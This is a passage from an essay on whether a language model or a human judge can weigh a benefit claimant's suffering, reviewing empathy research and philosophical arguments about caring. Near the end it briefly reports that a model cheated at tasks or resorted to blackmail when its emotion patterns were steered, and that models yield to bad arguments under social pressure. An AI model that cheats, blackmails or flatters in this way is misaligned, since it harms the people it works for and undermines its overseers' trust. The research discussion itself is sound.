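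Colour is an imperfect stand-in for pain. Blind participants can reason from touch, hearing and their feelings. The tests also measured what they knew about how animals look, and someone could answer every question correctly without knowing what grey looks like. In Cath's terms, the experiments measure how well bronze-standard knowledge spreads.

### What a text-only model recovered

A language model trained only on text has no sight, touch or hearing. Earlier researchers found that such models can still name the colours of common objects, reproduce the fact that red is closer to orange than to green, and draw approximate shapes. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) used a less familiar task. They asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various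 objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helps only one of the objects do its job.

Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the fairy-tale books and sweets. Individual sighted people's answers correlated on average at 0.72 with those of a larger sighted group, and blind people's answers correlated with that group's at 0.59. GPT-4's answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people, so text contains a good deal of this information. When the researchers looked only at the difference within each pair, GPT-4's answers correlated with those of the blind participants (0.6) but not reliably with those of the sighted ones (0.23). There were only 30 pairs, so this contrast may be partly due to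 chance.

A blind participant reasoned that a manual would need one colour to be easy to find among other booklets. GPT-4 has never seen a manual, but its answer began "Most I've seen". Sighted people wrote most of its training text, and it reproduced their way of talking along with their information. A model could produce a first-person account of pain in the same way.

This was a 2023 model, and many current ones also take in images and sound. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that this changes little, because the system receives numerical summaries of the pictures and does not explore the world with a body. That seems too dismissive about colour, since a model trained on photographs of elephants has much better evidence that they are grey than novels would give it. The argument is stronger for pain, since photographs don't show it and a video of Mrs Hallam's interview would show a woman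 sitting still for forty minutes.

Hearing the speaker might help more. Quattrociocchi and colleagues note that a transcript leaves out tone of voice, so a model may take sarcasm or a threat at face value. If Mrs Hallam answered "Oh, I manage beautifully" in a bitter voice, a judge in the room would almost certainly notice. The researchers accept that models have improved at interpreting such remarks, but report that they typically still do worse than people, and that their performance drops when speech is indirect or culturally specific.

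### Text about a group and text by it

Much of the writing about disabled people is by people who aren't disabled. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether language models' output reflects this. They recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 American identities, including Black women, Baby Boomers and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered questions as themselves, while others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. They also instructed four models from 2023, the strongest of which was GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of each identity.

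The researchers then checked whether the models' answers were closer to the members' own answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They used six measures of similarity on four models, giving 24 comparisons per identity. When asked what it is like to belong to the group in America today, the models playing a person with impaired vision were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of the 24. The figure was 16 for a non-binary person and 23 for a White person. Political questions produced similar results for the first two identities but not for White people. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 playing a person with impaired vision mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

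Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which rarely records who wrote it. A blind woman who posts about immigration has no reason to mention that she is blind, so nothing connects her post with blindness. The phrase "a blind person" appears mostly in discussions of blind people, often written by sighted people. When a user asks for a blind person's view, the model writes in the style of those discussions. White people also seldom mention their own race, which would explain why the results for them were so poor.

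In a further experiment, the researchers replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. The answers for Black men and women often moved closer to what members of those groups had written, though they still differed. The result supports this explanation because people sign their posts with names more often than with demographic labels.

The models also made groups too uniform. Across 100 answers to the same question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five positions on a scale, and on nearly every measure all four models varied less than people did. Their non-binary characters repeatedly complained that others ignored their pronouns, while one real participant wrote that it was complicated because either "he" or "they" was fine. Increasing the randomness of GPT-4's word choice did not fix this, because its sentences became incoherent before its answers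 varied in meaning as much as people's.

Wang and colleagues blame the training objective, which they say rewards the most likely answer, but this is at best a partial explanation. Suppose that 70 out of 100 claimants would give answer A and 30 would give answer B. A model that assigns A the probability q has an average training loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q = 0.7. A model that had learned perfectly would therefore give the minority's answer 30% of the time. Post-training is a more likely cause, because if raters slightly prefer A, rewarding preferred answers can push A's probability well above 70%. Wang and colleagues also suspect post-training in the two GPT models. But one of the other models was trained on examples with the moralising answers removed, and it was too uniform as well, so the cause remains uncertain.

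They expected newer models to have the same faults as long as developers trained them on the same kind of text in the same way, and made no prediction for other methods. The 2026 test with invented citizens suggests that models still misrepresent groups. But it compared averages, so it doesn't show whether newer models still make the members of a group sound alike.

Wang and colleagues did not test benefit claimants or people with chronic pain, but people outside these groups often write about both. This is a reason to have the model in Mrs Hallam's appeal work from her own words in the file rather than from a general picture of claimants. It is a stronger reason not to let an agency that is designing its rules ask a model to play a claimant.

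### Suffering that nobody wrote down

Some suffering is never written down, so better use of the text would not help with it. Wang and colleagues point out that 37% of the world's people have never used the internet, and that some cultures pass on what they know mainly by speech. Other people can write but are afraid to. A domestic worker whose employer reads her messages will not write about him there, and Mrs Hallam might stay off the patients' forums if she thought the agency looked at them. People in the worst of a depression or a famine seldom have the strength to write. Many who might have described it later are dead, so the accounts come disproportionately from survivors.

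Infants and animals have never written about their suffering. Adults can record how a baby cries or how a lame cow walks, and these records are evidence, but the adults decide what is worth recording. When surgeons operated on infants without pain relief, they could write up the operations but their patients could not. A language model can write fluently about any of these lives, but readers cannot tell from the prose how little of it came from anyone who lived them.

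Human judges depend on the same record to learn about most of the suffering in the world. Brandt has never had epilepsy or been in prison, and what he knows about either he has mostly read or heard from others. Adair is in the same position for everything outside her one condition. The objection that a machine judge only knows about suffering secondhand is therefore weak, because the same is true of every judge in nearly every case.

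The objection is still right that people have sources other than words. Brandt has watched a colleague lower himself into a chair and has held a screaming baby who couldn't describe its pain, and he can use his own pain to imagine theirs. These sources add least for a condition like back pain, which thousands of people have described in detail, and most for conditions with few descriptions. Even then, they only give him an opportunity to understand, which the surgeons also had and did not take.

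Judges also miss different things. If Brandt overlooks something about Mrs Hallam's condition, Adair may catch it on appeal. An agency that used one language model for every claim would have the same gaps in every decision, and a second opinion from the same model would not reveal them.

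## Whether people who have suffered judge others' suffering better

Judge Adair's years of chronic pain give her a chance to understand Mrs Hallam, but she may not take it. Psychologists have tested whether people tend to use such chances, but in different ways. Some measure compassion, meaning how sorry people feel for a sufferer and how much they want to help. Others measure accuracy by comparing people's guesses about somebody's feelings with what that person reports. A tribunal judge must also be fair, and fairness is harder to test because somebody first has to decide what each claimant deserves.

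Adair could have any of these without the others. She might feel very sorry for Mrs Hallam, mistake her anger at the agency for despair, and still decide the appeal correctly.

### Experience and compassion

Most of the older research on compassion supports Adair's view. Ruttan, McDonnell and Nordgren (2015) review it in *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* before arguing for an exception. In a 1996 study by Batson and colleagues, people who had had acne when younger felt more compassion for a teenager with acne than other people did. In 1994 Christy and Voigt found that adults who had been abused as children were more likely to say they would step in if they saw someone abusing a child, though this doesn't show that they would.

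In one online study and one laboratory study, Lim and DeSteno's *Suffering and Compassion* (2016) found that people who had been through more severe adversity of any kind reported more empathy. Empathy was associated with a lasting tendency to feel compassion, which was associated with efforts to relieve other people's suffering. One explanation is that compassion helps people cope by strengthening social ties (BPS Research Digest, 2016). In four later experiments, Lim and DeSteno studied the tendency to feel no more for many victims than for a few. People who had faced more adversity overcame this tendency more easily, apparently because they were more confident that they could help.

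The link is a correlation, so it may have other causes. For example, people who readily notice distress may also remember more of it in their own lives. Lim and DeSteno later traced the effect largely to guilt connected with past hardship, according to the British Psychological Society. If so, some of Adair's sympathy for Mrs Hallam may come from unease about her own recovery.

People can feel more compassion for others without judging their feelings more accurately. In 2010 Sara Hodges and colleagues showed recordings of new mothers to 60 women, of whom 20 had never had children, 20 were pregnant for the first time and 20 had just given birth. Women whose experience was closer to the mothers' expressed more concern, and the mothers felt better understood when they saw these women's responses. But these women were no better at working out what the mothers had felt. Those who had just given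 birth tended to project their own experiences onto the mothers.

### When former sufferers are harsher

Ruttan and colleagues accept that people usually feel more for someone going through what they went through, but argue that this reverses when the other person fails to cope.

Their first experiment took place at a polar plunge, an event where people jump into icy water. They had 54 participants read about Pat, who waits in his swimming trunks, decides he can't bear the cold and goes home. They randomly assigned participants to read the story either before their own plunge or within a week afterwards. On a scale from 1 to 7, compassion for Pat averaged 4.60 among those who had yet to jump and 3.54 among those who had jumped. Contempt averaged 1.90 in the first group and 2.98 in the second.

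The plungers may simply have learned that icy water is not so bad. To test this explanation, Ruttan and colleagues used a tiring test in which students memorised nine-digit numbers for 20 minutes. The 135 participants rated the competence, from 0 to 100, of an employee who had become too tired to finish the same test. Students still tired from the test gave an average of 54, those who had never taken it gave 47, and those who had taken it a week earlier gave 42. Willingness to rehire the employee followed the same order. The researchers argue that knowledge of the test can't explain the harsher ratings given a week later, because the tired students had that knowledge too.

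In the third experiment, researchers told 227 Americans recruited online about a man who cannot find work and starts selling drugs. Compassion averaged 5.15 among people looking for work, 4.78 among those who had never been unemployed, and 4.36 among those who had been unemployed but now had jobs. The last group also thought unemployment was easier to overcome, which statistically accounted for some of their lower compassion.

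In the fourth experiment, 323 people read one of three stories about a high-school boy. Their average compassion for him, again on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows.

| What the boy does | Former victims of bullying | People with no history of bullying |
|---|---|---|
| Puts up with bullying | 5.98 | 5.68 |
| Lashes out at bullies and bystanders | 4.89 | 5.43 |
| Commits the same violence out of grief for a sibling | 4.15 | 4.05 |

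Former victims distinguished more sharply than other people between coping with bullying and failing to cope. The difference between the first two rows is 1.09 points for them and 0.25 for everyone else. They were not harsher in general, since they were about as sympathetic as other people to the grieving boy and slightly more sympathetic to the one who put up with bullying.

Few people expect this. Ruttan and colleagues asked 112 other people which of two teachers would punish the violent boy more lightly, one who had overcome bullying as a teenager or one who had never been bullied. Ninety-nine chose the teacher who had overcome bullying, including 42 of the 45 who had been bullied themselves.

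Adair's reaction to Mrs Hallam may therefore depend on how the file describes her. Adair may be kinder than Brandt if it says that Mrs Hallam sat through a forty-minute interview without complaining. If it emphasizes that she gave up her job, Adair may remember going back to her own job and be less kind.

### The hot-cold empathy gap

Ruttan and colleagues base their explanation on the hot-cold empathy gap, which George Loewenstein described in 1996. People in a calm or "cold" state underestimate how strongly a "hot" state such as hunger, fear or pain affects behaviour. Dieters who aren't hungry, for example, underestimate how much hunger will affect what they eat. They do this even if they have often been hungry, because people can remember the circumstances of a feeling and roughly how strong it was without feeling it again. Adair may remember which winter was the worst but be unable to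 feel again what made her cancel everything that winter.

She also knows that she got through it. People tend to judge a task to be easier once they have completed it. Ruttan and colleagues think this combines with the faded memory to make the ordeal look manageable, so that somebody who is not managing it looks weak.

How the ordeal ended may matter too. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found in 1993 that adding a few moments of milder pain to the end of a painful episode can make people remember the whole episode as less intense. Ruttan and colleagues therefore expect people whose distress eased towards the end to be harsher on those who fail. If Adair's pain faded slowly over several months, this prediction would apply to her.

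In Cath's terms, Adair has gold-standard knowledge of chronic pain, but she has to consult it in a cold state. Ruttan and colleagues suggest that people could write down their views while still struggling. Failing that, they could think less about their own case and more about how often other people fail. Adair could ask what share of manual workers with six years of back pain ever return to work, as could Brandt or a language model.

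### How much these experiments prove

To choose between Adair and Brandt, we need to compare people who have recovered from an ordeal with people who never had it. The main statistical tests in the fatigue and unemployment experiments instead compared the recovered group with the other two groups combined, and the people who were still suffering raised the combined average.

The published averages and spreads allow a rough comparison between former sufferers and people with no experience. The p-value is about 0.12 for the employee's competence, if the three groups were the same size, and about 0.07 for compassion towards the unemployed man. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ, and psychologists usually want it below 0.05. So neither experiment alone gives much reason to think that former sufferers are harsher than people with no experience.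 The experiments are better evidence that people who are still suffering are kinder than people who have recovered.

The polar plunge and bullying experiments compare the right groups, with p-values for compassion of 0.019 and 0.033. But the plunge experiment had only 54 participants, and those who answered beforehand were waiting to jump into icy water. Some were presumably frightened, which may have made them unusually sympathetic to Pat. In the bullying experiment, the p-value for participants' general opinion of the violent boy was 0.054. The results all point in the same direction, but they come from one team, and several are close enough to the usual 0.05 threshold that an independent repeat could easily fail.

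All the experiments also used short stories about strangers. Participants had no file to read and no legal test to apply, and nobody would lose an income because of their answers. Research on real judges is a better guide to what Adair would do in a tribunal.

Even if the effect is real, less compassion may not mean worse judgment. The bullied boy injured bystanders and the unemployed man sold drugs, so a harsher view of them could be the right one. Ruttan and colleagues acknowledge that people who have been through an ordeal are often correct about what is possible. The tired students may instead have been too lenient on the employee. We can't tell from the experiment, because nobody had established how competent he was.

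### Reading another person's feelings

Researchers can at least check the accuracy of people's judgements against what the sufferers themselves report. In *Different faces of empathy*, Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) showed about 800 Americans videos of women describing their own bad experiences, such as a cheating partner or a parent's illness. The viewers rated how strongly each woman felt ten emotions, including anger, fear and guilt, from 0 to 6. The women rated their own emotions on the same scales.

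A viewer's error is the sum of the absolute differences between a woman's own ratings of ten emotions and the viewer's guesses at those ratings. In the first of four studies, the average error was about 16, or 1.6 points per emotion.

Viewers who had been through something similar were less accurate in all four studies, although the researchers and about four-fifths of the people they asked had expected them to do better. The pooled effect was −0.37, so viewers who were one standard deviation more familiar with an experience were on average 0.37 standard deviations less accurate. In the fourth study, viewers more familiar with the experience tended to be more distressed while watching, and more distressed viewers tended to make larger errors. Concern for the speaker had a small effect in the other direction. Israelashvili and colleagues think that painful memories make viewers focus on themselves,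 and that people who can keep their own distress down may still benefit from having had the experience.

A study described in PsyPost's *Childhood adversity associated with increased emotional response to others' suffering in adulthood* (2023) also found that people with negative childhood memories reported more distress when they saw others suffer. The researchers caution that this distress may not make people more helpful.

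Israelashvili and colleagues measured experience loosely. They asked viewers how familiar they were with what the speaker described, and gave as examples that it had happened to them "or to someone I know", so a man whose sister had a cheating husband could score highly. Viewers who tend to choose high numbers would also report more familiarity and overrate the speakers' emotions, which would make experience appear to reduce accuracy. The finding about concern suggests that this habit is not the whole explanation, since those viewers would have reported more concern as well.

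An experiment in the second study avoids both problems. The researchers had half the viewers say how they would feel in the speaker's situation before rating the speaker, and these viewers made larger errors. Because the researchers introduced this difference themselves, the result is better evidence of a cause than the link with past experience. It suggests that Adair and Brandt should both settle what Mrs Hallam feels before asking what they would feel in her place. Telling viewers to concentrate on the speaker's feelings did not make them more accurate.

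In *Experience Similarity, Mindful Awareness, and Accurate Interpersonal Understanding* (Kang, Cakar and colleagues, 2023), 77 people watched someone tell a true story, rated the speaker's emotions as they listened, and then recalled the story's details. People who had had a similar experience rated the emotions less accurately and remembered the facts less well. The sample was small, but the result about facts matters for a tribunal, and a habit of giving high ratings cannot explain it. If the same happened to Adair, she might later remember Mrs Hallam's account as more like her own history than it was. She could guard against this by rereading the transcript.

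Whether the suffering is over also matters. In another experiment, 63 young women watched interviews with seriously ill hospital patients. About half of the women had been diagnosed with depression at some time. When the women sorted photographs of the patients into groups, those who had been diagnosed divided the most distressed patients more finely than the others did. They did not offer more help overall, but they offered more to patients whose experiences they thought resembled their own. Women with more severe symptoms at the time of the experiment felt less concern for the distressed patients, offered them less help, and thought they needed less.

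This seems to conflict with the fatigue and unemployment experiments, where people who were still suffering were the kindest. But the tired students judged someone who had struggled with the test that had just tired them, while the women with depression judged people with serious physical illnesses. Depression may also leave people with little energy for others' troubles. So we can't assume that someone in pain would be a better judge of Mrs Hallam than Adair, who has recovered. The depression experiment also doesn't prove that women with current symptoms judged worse, since no one measured how much help the patients needed.

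### Testing a language model against people

Researchers can use the same method to compare a language model with people, by giving it transcripts of the women's stories, asking it to rate the ten emotions and adding up its errors. If the model feels nothing, no painful memory can distract it, so it would avoid one likely source of human error. But much of what people write about getting over unemployment or back pain comes from those who did get over it, and a model could learn from them to expect the same of Mrs Hallam.

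If the model made smaller errors than the average person, this would show that it can predict how people describe their feelings, but it might be little evidence that the model understands any particular speaker. Suppose a woman rates her sadness as 4 and three viewers guess 2, 4 and 6. The viewers are wrong by 1.3 points on average, yet the average of their guesses is exactly right. A model trained on text by millions of people may produce something close to a crowd's average guess, and so beat most individuals without using any cue that they missed. A fairer test would compare it with the combined guesses of several people.

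Average scores also don't show which speakers the model misreads. Lewis, Hodges and colleagues proposed in *Reading Between the Minds* that people use stereotypes to guess what new mothers are thinking, and guess more accurately as a result. If so, a model might score well by assuming that every speaker has the typical reaction to her situation. It would then misread a woman who was relieved to lose her job. Researchers would have to include such speakers and report the errors on them separately. They would also need new recordings, because the model's training text may have included published ones along with the answers.

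The choice of people to compare the model with also matters. Israelashvili and colleagues' results suggest that people without the experience may judge others' suffering better than former sufferers do. If the researchers tested the model only against former sufferers, a better score than theirs might not show that it had overcome its lack of experience.

A test of this kind would not measure compassion. Asking people whether they felt understood would not measure accuracy, since Hodges's new mothers felt better understood by women who were no better at reading them. The same caution applies when people rate a language model's advice as empathetic. Mrs Hallam might feel understood by a model that had badly underestimated how frightened she was.

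## Whether a judge must care about something to weigh harms

A judge who guesses exactly how frightened Mrs Hallam is must still decide how much her fear and pain should count. Many people think a machine could not do this because it has no "skin in the game". People use that phrase for two arguments, which support different conclusions.

### Paying for one's mistakes

The writer and former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb made the phrase famous with his 2018 book *Skin in the Game*. He argues that people judge more carefully when they suffer the consequences of their errors. He cites the code of Hammurabi, king of Babylon, which condemned a builder to death if a house he had built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows where he has skimped on the foundations, but an inspector may not. Taleb contrasts the builder with bankers who keep their bonuses from the good years and leave taxpayers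 to cover the losses when their bets fail. He also thinks stakes improve a profession by removing careless people from it. Reckless pilots die in crashes, so the surviving pilots are more careful on average even if none of them has learned anything.

Neither human judge does well by this standard. If Judge Brandt wrongly refuses Mrs Hallam, she goes without the money and he keeps his salary. A higher court may overturn him, but only if she has the energy to appeal again. His stake therefore makes him careful about decisions that somebody will challenge, which may not be the ones that do the most harm. If an official's managers complain about overpayments and he never hears from the people he wrongly refused, his stake makes him worse at judging claims.

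Taleb's argument leaves open whether a judge with no stake can weigh harms. It gives a reason to expect careless work from people who have no stake, but a language model with no wish to finish early may not need a stake to work carefully. Selection can also work on judges that have nothing to lose, since an agency can stop using a model that decides badly.

### Giving a damn

A more radical argument for the claim that a judge must care about something to weigh harms is constitutive, meaning that it makes caring part of what weighing is. On this view, a being to which nothing matters only sorts descriptions of harms. The argument's slogan comes from the philosopher John Haugeland, who said that computers "don't give a damn". *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, a book review in Philosophy Now, takes this to mean that they have no "skin in the game", which helps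 explain why people confuse this argument with the one about having something at stake.

*The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes on Haugeland's 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", retells his story of a friend whose pet rat was frightened by a dog and ran up her trouser leg. She "very sheepishly" let down her jeans to get it out, and passers-by applauded. German has different words for "sheepish" depending on whether it means simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating that the incident was embarrassing, and that this requires a sense of oneself as someone who can be embarrassed.

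Another of his examples is a fable of Aesop's in which a snake kills a farmer's son, the farmer cuts off its tail, and the snake bites all his animals. The farmer then brings the snake sweets and proposes they call it even. The snake refuses because the farmer will never forget his son and the snake will never forget its tail. A reader given only a list of each side's injuries might think the farmer's offer reasonable.

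Language models can now translate the story about the rat and explain why the snake refuses. If they have no sense of self, Haugeland was wrong about what a translator needs. His defenders can answer that choosing the right word is not the same as understanding it. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland’s understanding*, applies Haugeland's essay to language models and argues that understanding is impossible without care and the capacity to take responsibility. That protects Haugeland's argument from the evidence, but if a model can choose every word correctly without understanding, it might also decide every appeal correctly without it.

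The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith developed Haugeland's remark in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. In the abstract of a talk, Smith defined "reckoning" as the calculative rationality that computers excel at. He contrasted it with judgment, which he called "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" (quoted in Melanie Mitchell, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, 2026). For Smith, a system capable of judgment has to tell right from wrong, and the difference has to matter to it. It must also care about the world itself, not only its own representations of it.

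In Mrs Hallam's case, an official would be reckoning if he added up the points that a benefit rule awards for each thing she cannot do. He would be judging if he wanted to know whether the assessor's note gives a fair picture of her, and took trouble to find out. A bored official who copies the note into his decision isn't judging either. Smith could accept this, because he described judgment as a standard that human thinking should aspire to. He feared that people would be so impressed by reckoning that they would come to expect little else of one another.

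Smith used "dispassionate" to mean fair and open-minded. He wanted a judge who cares about getting the case right, but the judge need not gain or lose anything by the result. His argument is therefore compatible with the judge having no skin in the game in Taleb's sense.

### Véliz's moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, sets out a similar argument in more detail. In philosophy, zombies are imaginary beings that duplicate people but have no inner experience. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and protect the weak much as people do, without feeling anything. Véliz thinks that algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some of their functions, and that neither can be a moral agent. She calls a being sentient if it can at least feel pleasure and pain, and her reasoning is roughly as follows.

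1. Algorithms are not sentient.
2. Only a being that knows pain from experience can understand what it means to inflict it.
3. Only a being that feels can value anything.
4. Only a being that values something can act for moral reasons.
5. Only a being that can act for moral reasons is accountable for what it does.
6. So algorithms are not accountable, and they are not moral agents.

Véliz admits that she cannot prove step 1, but says she cannot prove that rocks don't feel either, and puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks algorithms feel. Barrow (2022), in *Moral Zombies*, replies that rocks don't affect the world the way algorithms do. He thinks sentience is a problematic test for something as practical as liability, because nobody can observe it from outside.

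Step 2 is less demanding than it sounds. Véliz accepts that someone who has never given birth can feel for a woman in labour, so Judge Brandt's week of backache more than meets the requirement. But it would be absurd to deny that people who cannot feel pain, like Mørch's Mary before her cure, are moral agents. Véliz could answer that they know grief and humiliation, which hurt in another way. The more she relaxes the requirement, however, the less a judge's own feelings have to do with the harm he is weighing, and the more he depends on what others tell him about it.

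In support of step 3, Véliz writes that for an AI that feels nothing, values would at most be "items on a list", perhaps with a number for each one's weight. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) describes a possible exception, the philosophical Vulcan, which is conscious but never has a pleasant or unpleasant experience. A Vulcan could still endorse some aims by reasoning and notice when something frustrated them. The paper is concerned with what we might owe such a being, not how well it would judge. But if Vulcans are possible, valuing does not require pleasure or pain, though it may still require consciousness.

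Formosa and colleagues discuss bacteria, which swim towards food and away from harmful substances without being aware of anything. A bacterium has its survival at stake but presumably values nothing, so giving a machine a stake would not be enough to make it care.

Barrow notes that step 4 depends on David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act morally. Followers of Immanuel Kant would disagree, since they think that recognising a duty can be enough. Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She says the robot is following an instruction, because it has no desires and no idea how aching arms feel. That may be right about the robot's motives, but a tribunal needs to know whether its adviser has correctly judged how heavy the bags are for this person, not what moves the adviser. Step 4 doesn't rule out a correct judgement.

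Véliz also claims that people can only programme an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This fits the software she discusses, such as programs that find customers for poor-quality colleges. Language models do change their answers when users argue with them, but the study of nine models under social pressure found that they also do so when the arguments are bad. A system that responded to reasons would change its answer for a good argument but not for a bad one.

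Some philosophers reject step 5. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders hold that an agent is accountable for any good or evil of which it is the source, whether or not it has a mind. Véliz replies that if people blame algorithms, the designers will escape blame and become more reckless. Locking a robot in a cell would not punish it either, because it doesn't value its freedom. This is a good reason for Mrs Hallam to pursue the agency rather than its software, but it doesn't show that the software weighed her pain wrongly. (Robert Sparrow, drawing on Raimond Gaita, would object to the machine's authority even if it had weighed her pain correctly.)

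Formosa and colleagues think current systems lack even basic agency, but they don't accept that Véliz's conclusion applies to every possible machine. They suggest that a future system could count as a moral agent in a limited sense, even without consciousness, if it could identify the relevant considerations, weigh competing principles and decide well in a wide range of new cases. They admit that such a system might only appear to deliberate.

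### Caring without a stake

One reply to the constitutive argument is that correct weighing needs only correct information about what matters to other people. A solicitor who divides a dead woman's belongings between her two daughters may find her teapot hideous and the work dull. He still knows which daughter should have the teapot if he learns that one would give up the car for it and the other would not give up even something minor.

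The solicitor's task is easy because each daughter has already weighed things for herself. Nobody has weighed Mrs Hallam's pain against the public's money. Even the value sets that NICE uses come from surveys of people who would mind being in pain, so a system that used them would borrow its weights from people to whom things matter. But Judge Brandt also borrows weights, from statutes and earlier decisions, and it would be odd to say that whenever he follows them he is only sorting descriptions.

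Caring about others also differs from having a personal stake. Brandt may badly want the right result for Mrs Hallam even though he will never see her again. Psychopaths have plenty to lose, but Véliz describes them as feeling no guilt and no apparent sympathy for their victims. She uses them to show that intelligence doesn't guarantee moral agency, and she holds that sentience is necessary for it but not sufficient. Still, caring about someone usually means that her troubles can upset you, so a being that nothing could please or upset might be unable to care, even if caring requires no other stake.

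A person can also judge well when she has almost nothing left to lose. Suppose a retired doctor has a few days to live, and morphine has taken away her pain and most of her fear. If a colleague asks her which of two patients needs a bed more urgently, her answer may be as good as any she gave in her career. This case counts against the view that a judge needs a stake at the time of judging. It counts less against the constitutive argument, because the doctor spent decades caring whether her patients lived, and may still care.

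The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, who comes closer to a judge without feelings. A brain tumour and the operation to remove it had damaged his frontal lobes. He still did well on tests of intelligence and moral reasoning, but he felt very little, and his decisions about work and money were disastrous. He could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. His case fits a remark by the philosopher David Shoemaker, whom Véliz quotes, that without emotional investment "all options are on an equal footing". It is weaker evidence about machines, because the damage may have impaired other abilities as well as Elliot's feelings, and a language model doesn't usually get stuck when a user asks it to choose.

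### Differences that no rule mentions

Weights that a judge borrows from others are least useful when a case is new. Véliz thinks that nobody can reduce morality to a set of rules, so an algorithm can only follow proxies for what matters. A programmer who wants to stop it from causing suffering might tell it not to make people cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccination, but cases nobody thought of will still come up. Melanie Mitchell makes a similar point with a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside.

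Suppose the agency tells its model to ignore how calm claimants look. Then one claimant knits throughout her interview, and another drives herself there. The first may be knitting to distract herself from her back pain, while driving may show that the second can sit for longer than she says. The agency's rule covers neither case. According to Véliz, people deal with a new situation by imagining how their actions would affect others and noticing their own reactions, which she calls an "internal moral lab". A judge who winces at the thought of refusing the knitter has a reason to look at her case again, even if nobody has ever written about knitting.

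But language models generalise from a huge number of examples rather than working from a list of rules and exceptions, so a model might well connect the knitting with patients' descriptions of how they distract themselves. Wincing is also an unreliable guide to harm, since Haidt's participants condemned acts that harmed nobody.

Tests could help, though they are harder to design than in other subjects. Mitchell mentions that AI systems have won gold medals in mathematics competitions, where the problems are new but an expert can check the proof. The knitter's case has no agreed answer to check against. Researchers could ask experienced judges to decide such cases independently, and then see whether a model picks out the same differences. If it consistently did, defenders of the constitutive argument could still say that it was not really weighing harms. But that would be a claim about what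 weighing is, and Mrs Hallam could not use it to predict how well the model would decide her appeal.

Some models have made errors that seem to come from sorting descriptions rather than weighing harms. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a finding that a model consistently rejected harassing a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse but accepted torturing a woman to prevent one. Someone who weighed the two harms would be unlikely to object only to the harassment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues attribute the result to post-training, which may have taught the model to react more strongly to "harass" than to "torture". People's moral answers can also change with the wording of a question, so the result doesn't rule out that the model weighs harms.

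### Whether models prefer or feel anything

Quattrociocchi and colleagues state that a language model has no preferences or motivations, and no internal states beyond the numbers it computes with. They did not test this, but argue that training only adjusts statistical tendencies. But one could also describe a person's brain as only passing electrical and chemical signals, and that would not show that the person has no preferences.

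In 2024 Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues adapted a kind of test that biologists use on animals. Hermit crabs leave their shells when given electric shocks, but they put up with stronger shocks before leaving a shell they like, which suggests that they trade something like pain against something they want. Keeling and colleagues had language models play a game for points and told them that the best-scoring option would cause pain, or that a worse-scoring one would bring pleasure. In at least one version of the game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two other models mostly gave up points once the pain or pleasure was intense enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to avoid the pain however mild it was.

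Those models are long out of date. A more basic problem is that the experiment gave them the word "pain" instead of the real shocks the crabs received. A system that had learned how people write about pain could make the same choices without caring about anything.

Two studies in 2025 looked for preferences more generally. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that larger models chose more consistently. In some cases, the choices ranked the models themselves above people. Consistent choices are some evidence of preferences, but a weighted list of the kind Véliz describes would also produce consistent choices. Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared models' stated preferences with their behavior in a virtual environment, where they could move around and pick topics of conversation. The two often matched, more closely in some models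 than in others. However, the models' answers to a questionnaire about well-being changed when the researchers altered the prompts in ways that should not have mattered. Tagliabue and Dung were unsure whether they had measured welfare.

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic found patterns of activity in one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, that represent emotion concepts such as desperation. When they changed these patterns, the model's preferences changed, and so did how often it cheated at tasks or resorted to blackmail. This goes further than asking a model how it feels, because it shows that the patterns influence behaviour. The researchers call the patterns functional emotions and say that these do not imply that the model feels anything.

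None of these experiments tested whether such preferences or emotions make a model better at weighing harms to other people. The results on cheating and blackmail suggest that some of these preferences or emotions could make it behave worse. A model's preferences would help Mrs Hallam only if one of them was about how claimants fare, and preferring one topic of conversation to another is not evidence of such a preference.

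## Vulnerability, dependence and the authority to judge

If only somebody who shares Mrs Hallam's condition has the standing to judge her pain, a machine that weighed it correctly might still be the wrong judge for her. People who make this claim about authority often have vulnerability in mind. Human beings are open to harm and depend on others for protection or care, while a language model never needs physical care. But claimants' vulnerability doesn't by itself show that their judges must be vulnerable too.

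### Whose vulnerability matters

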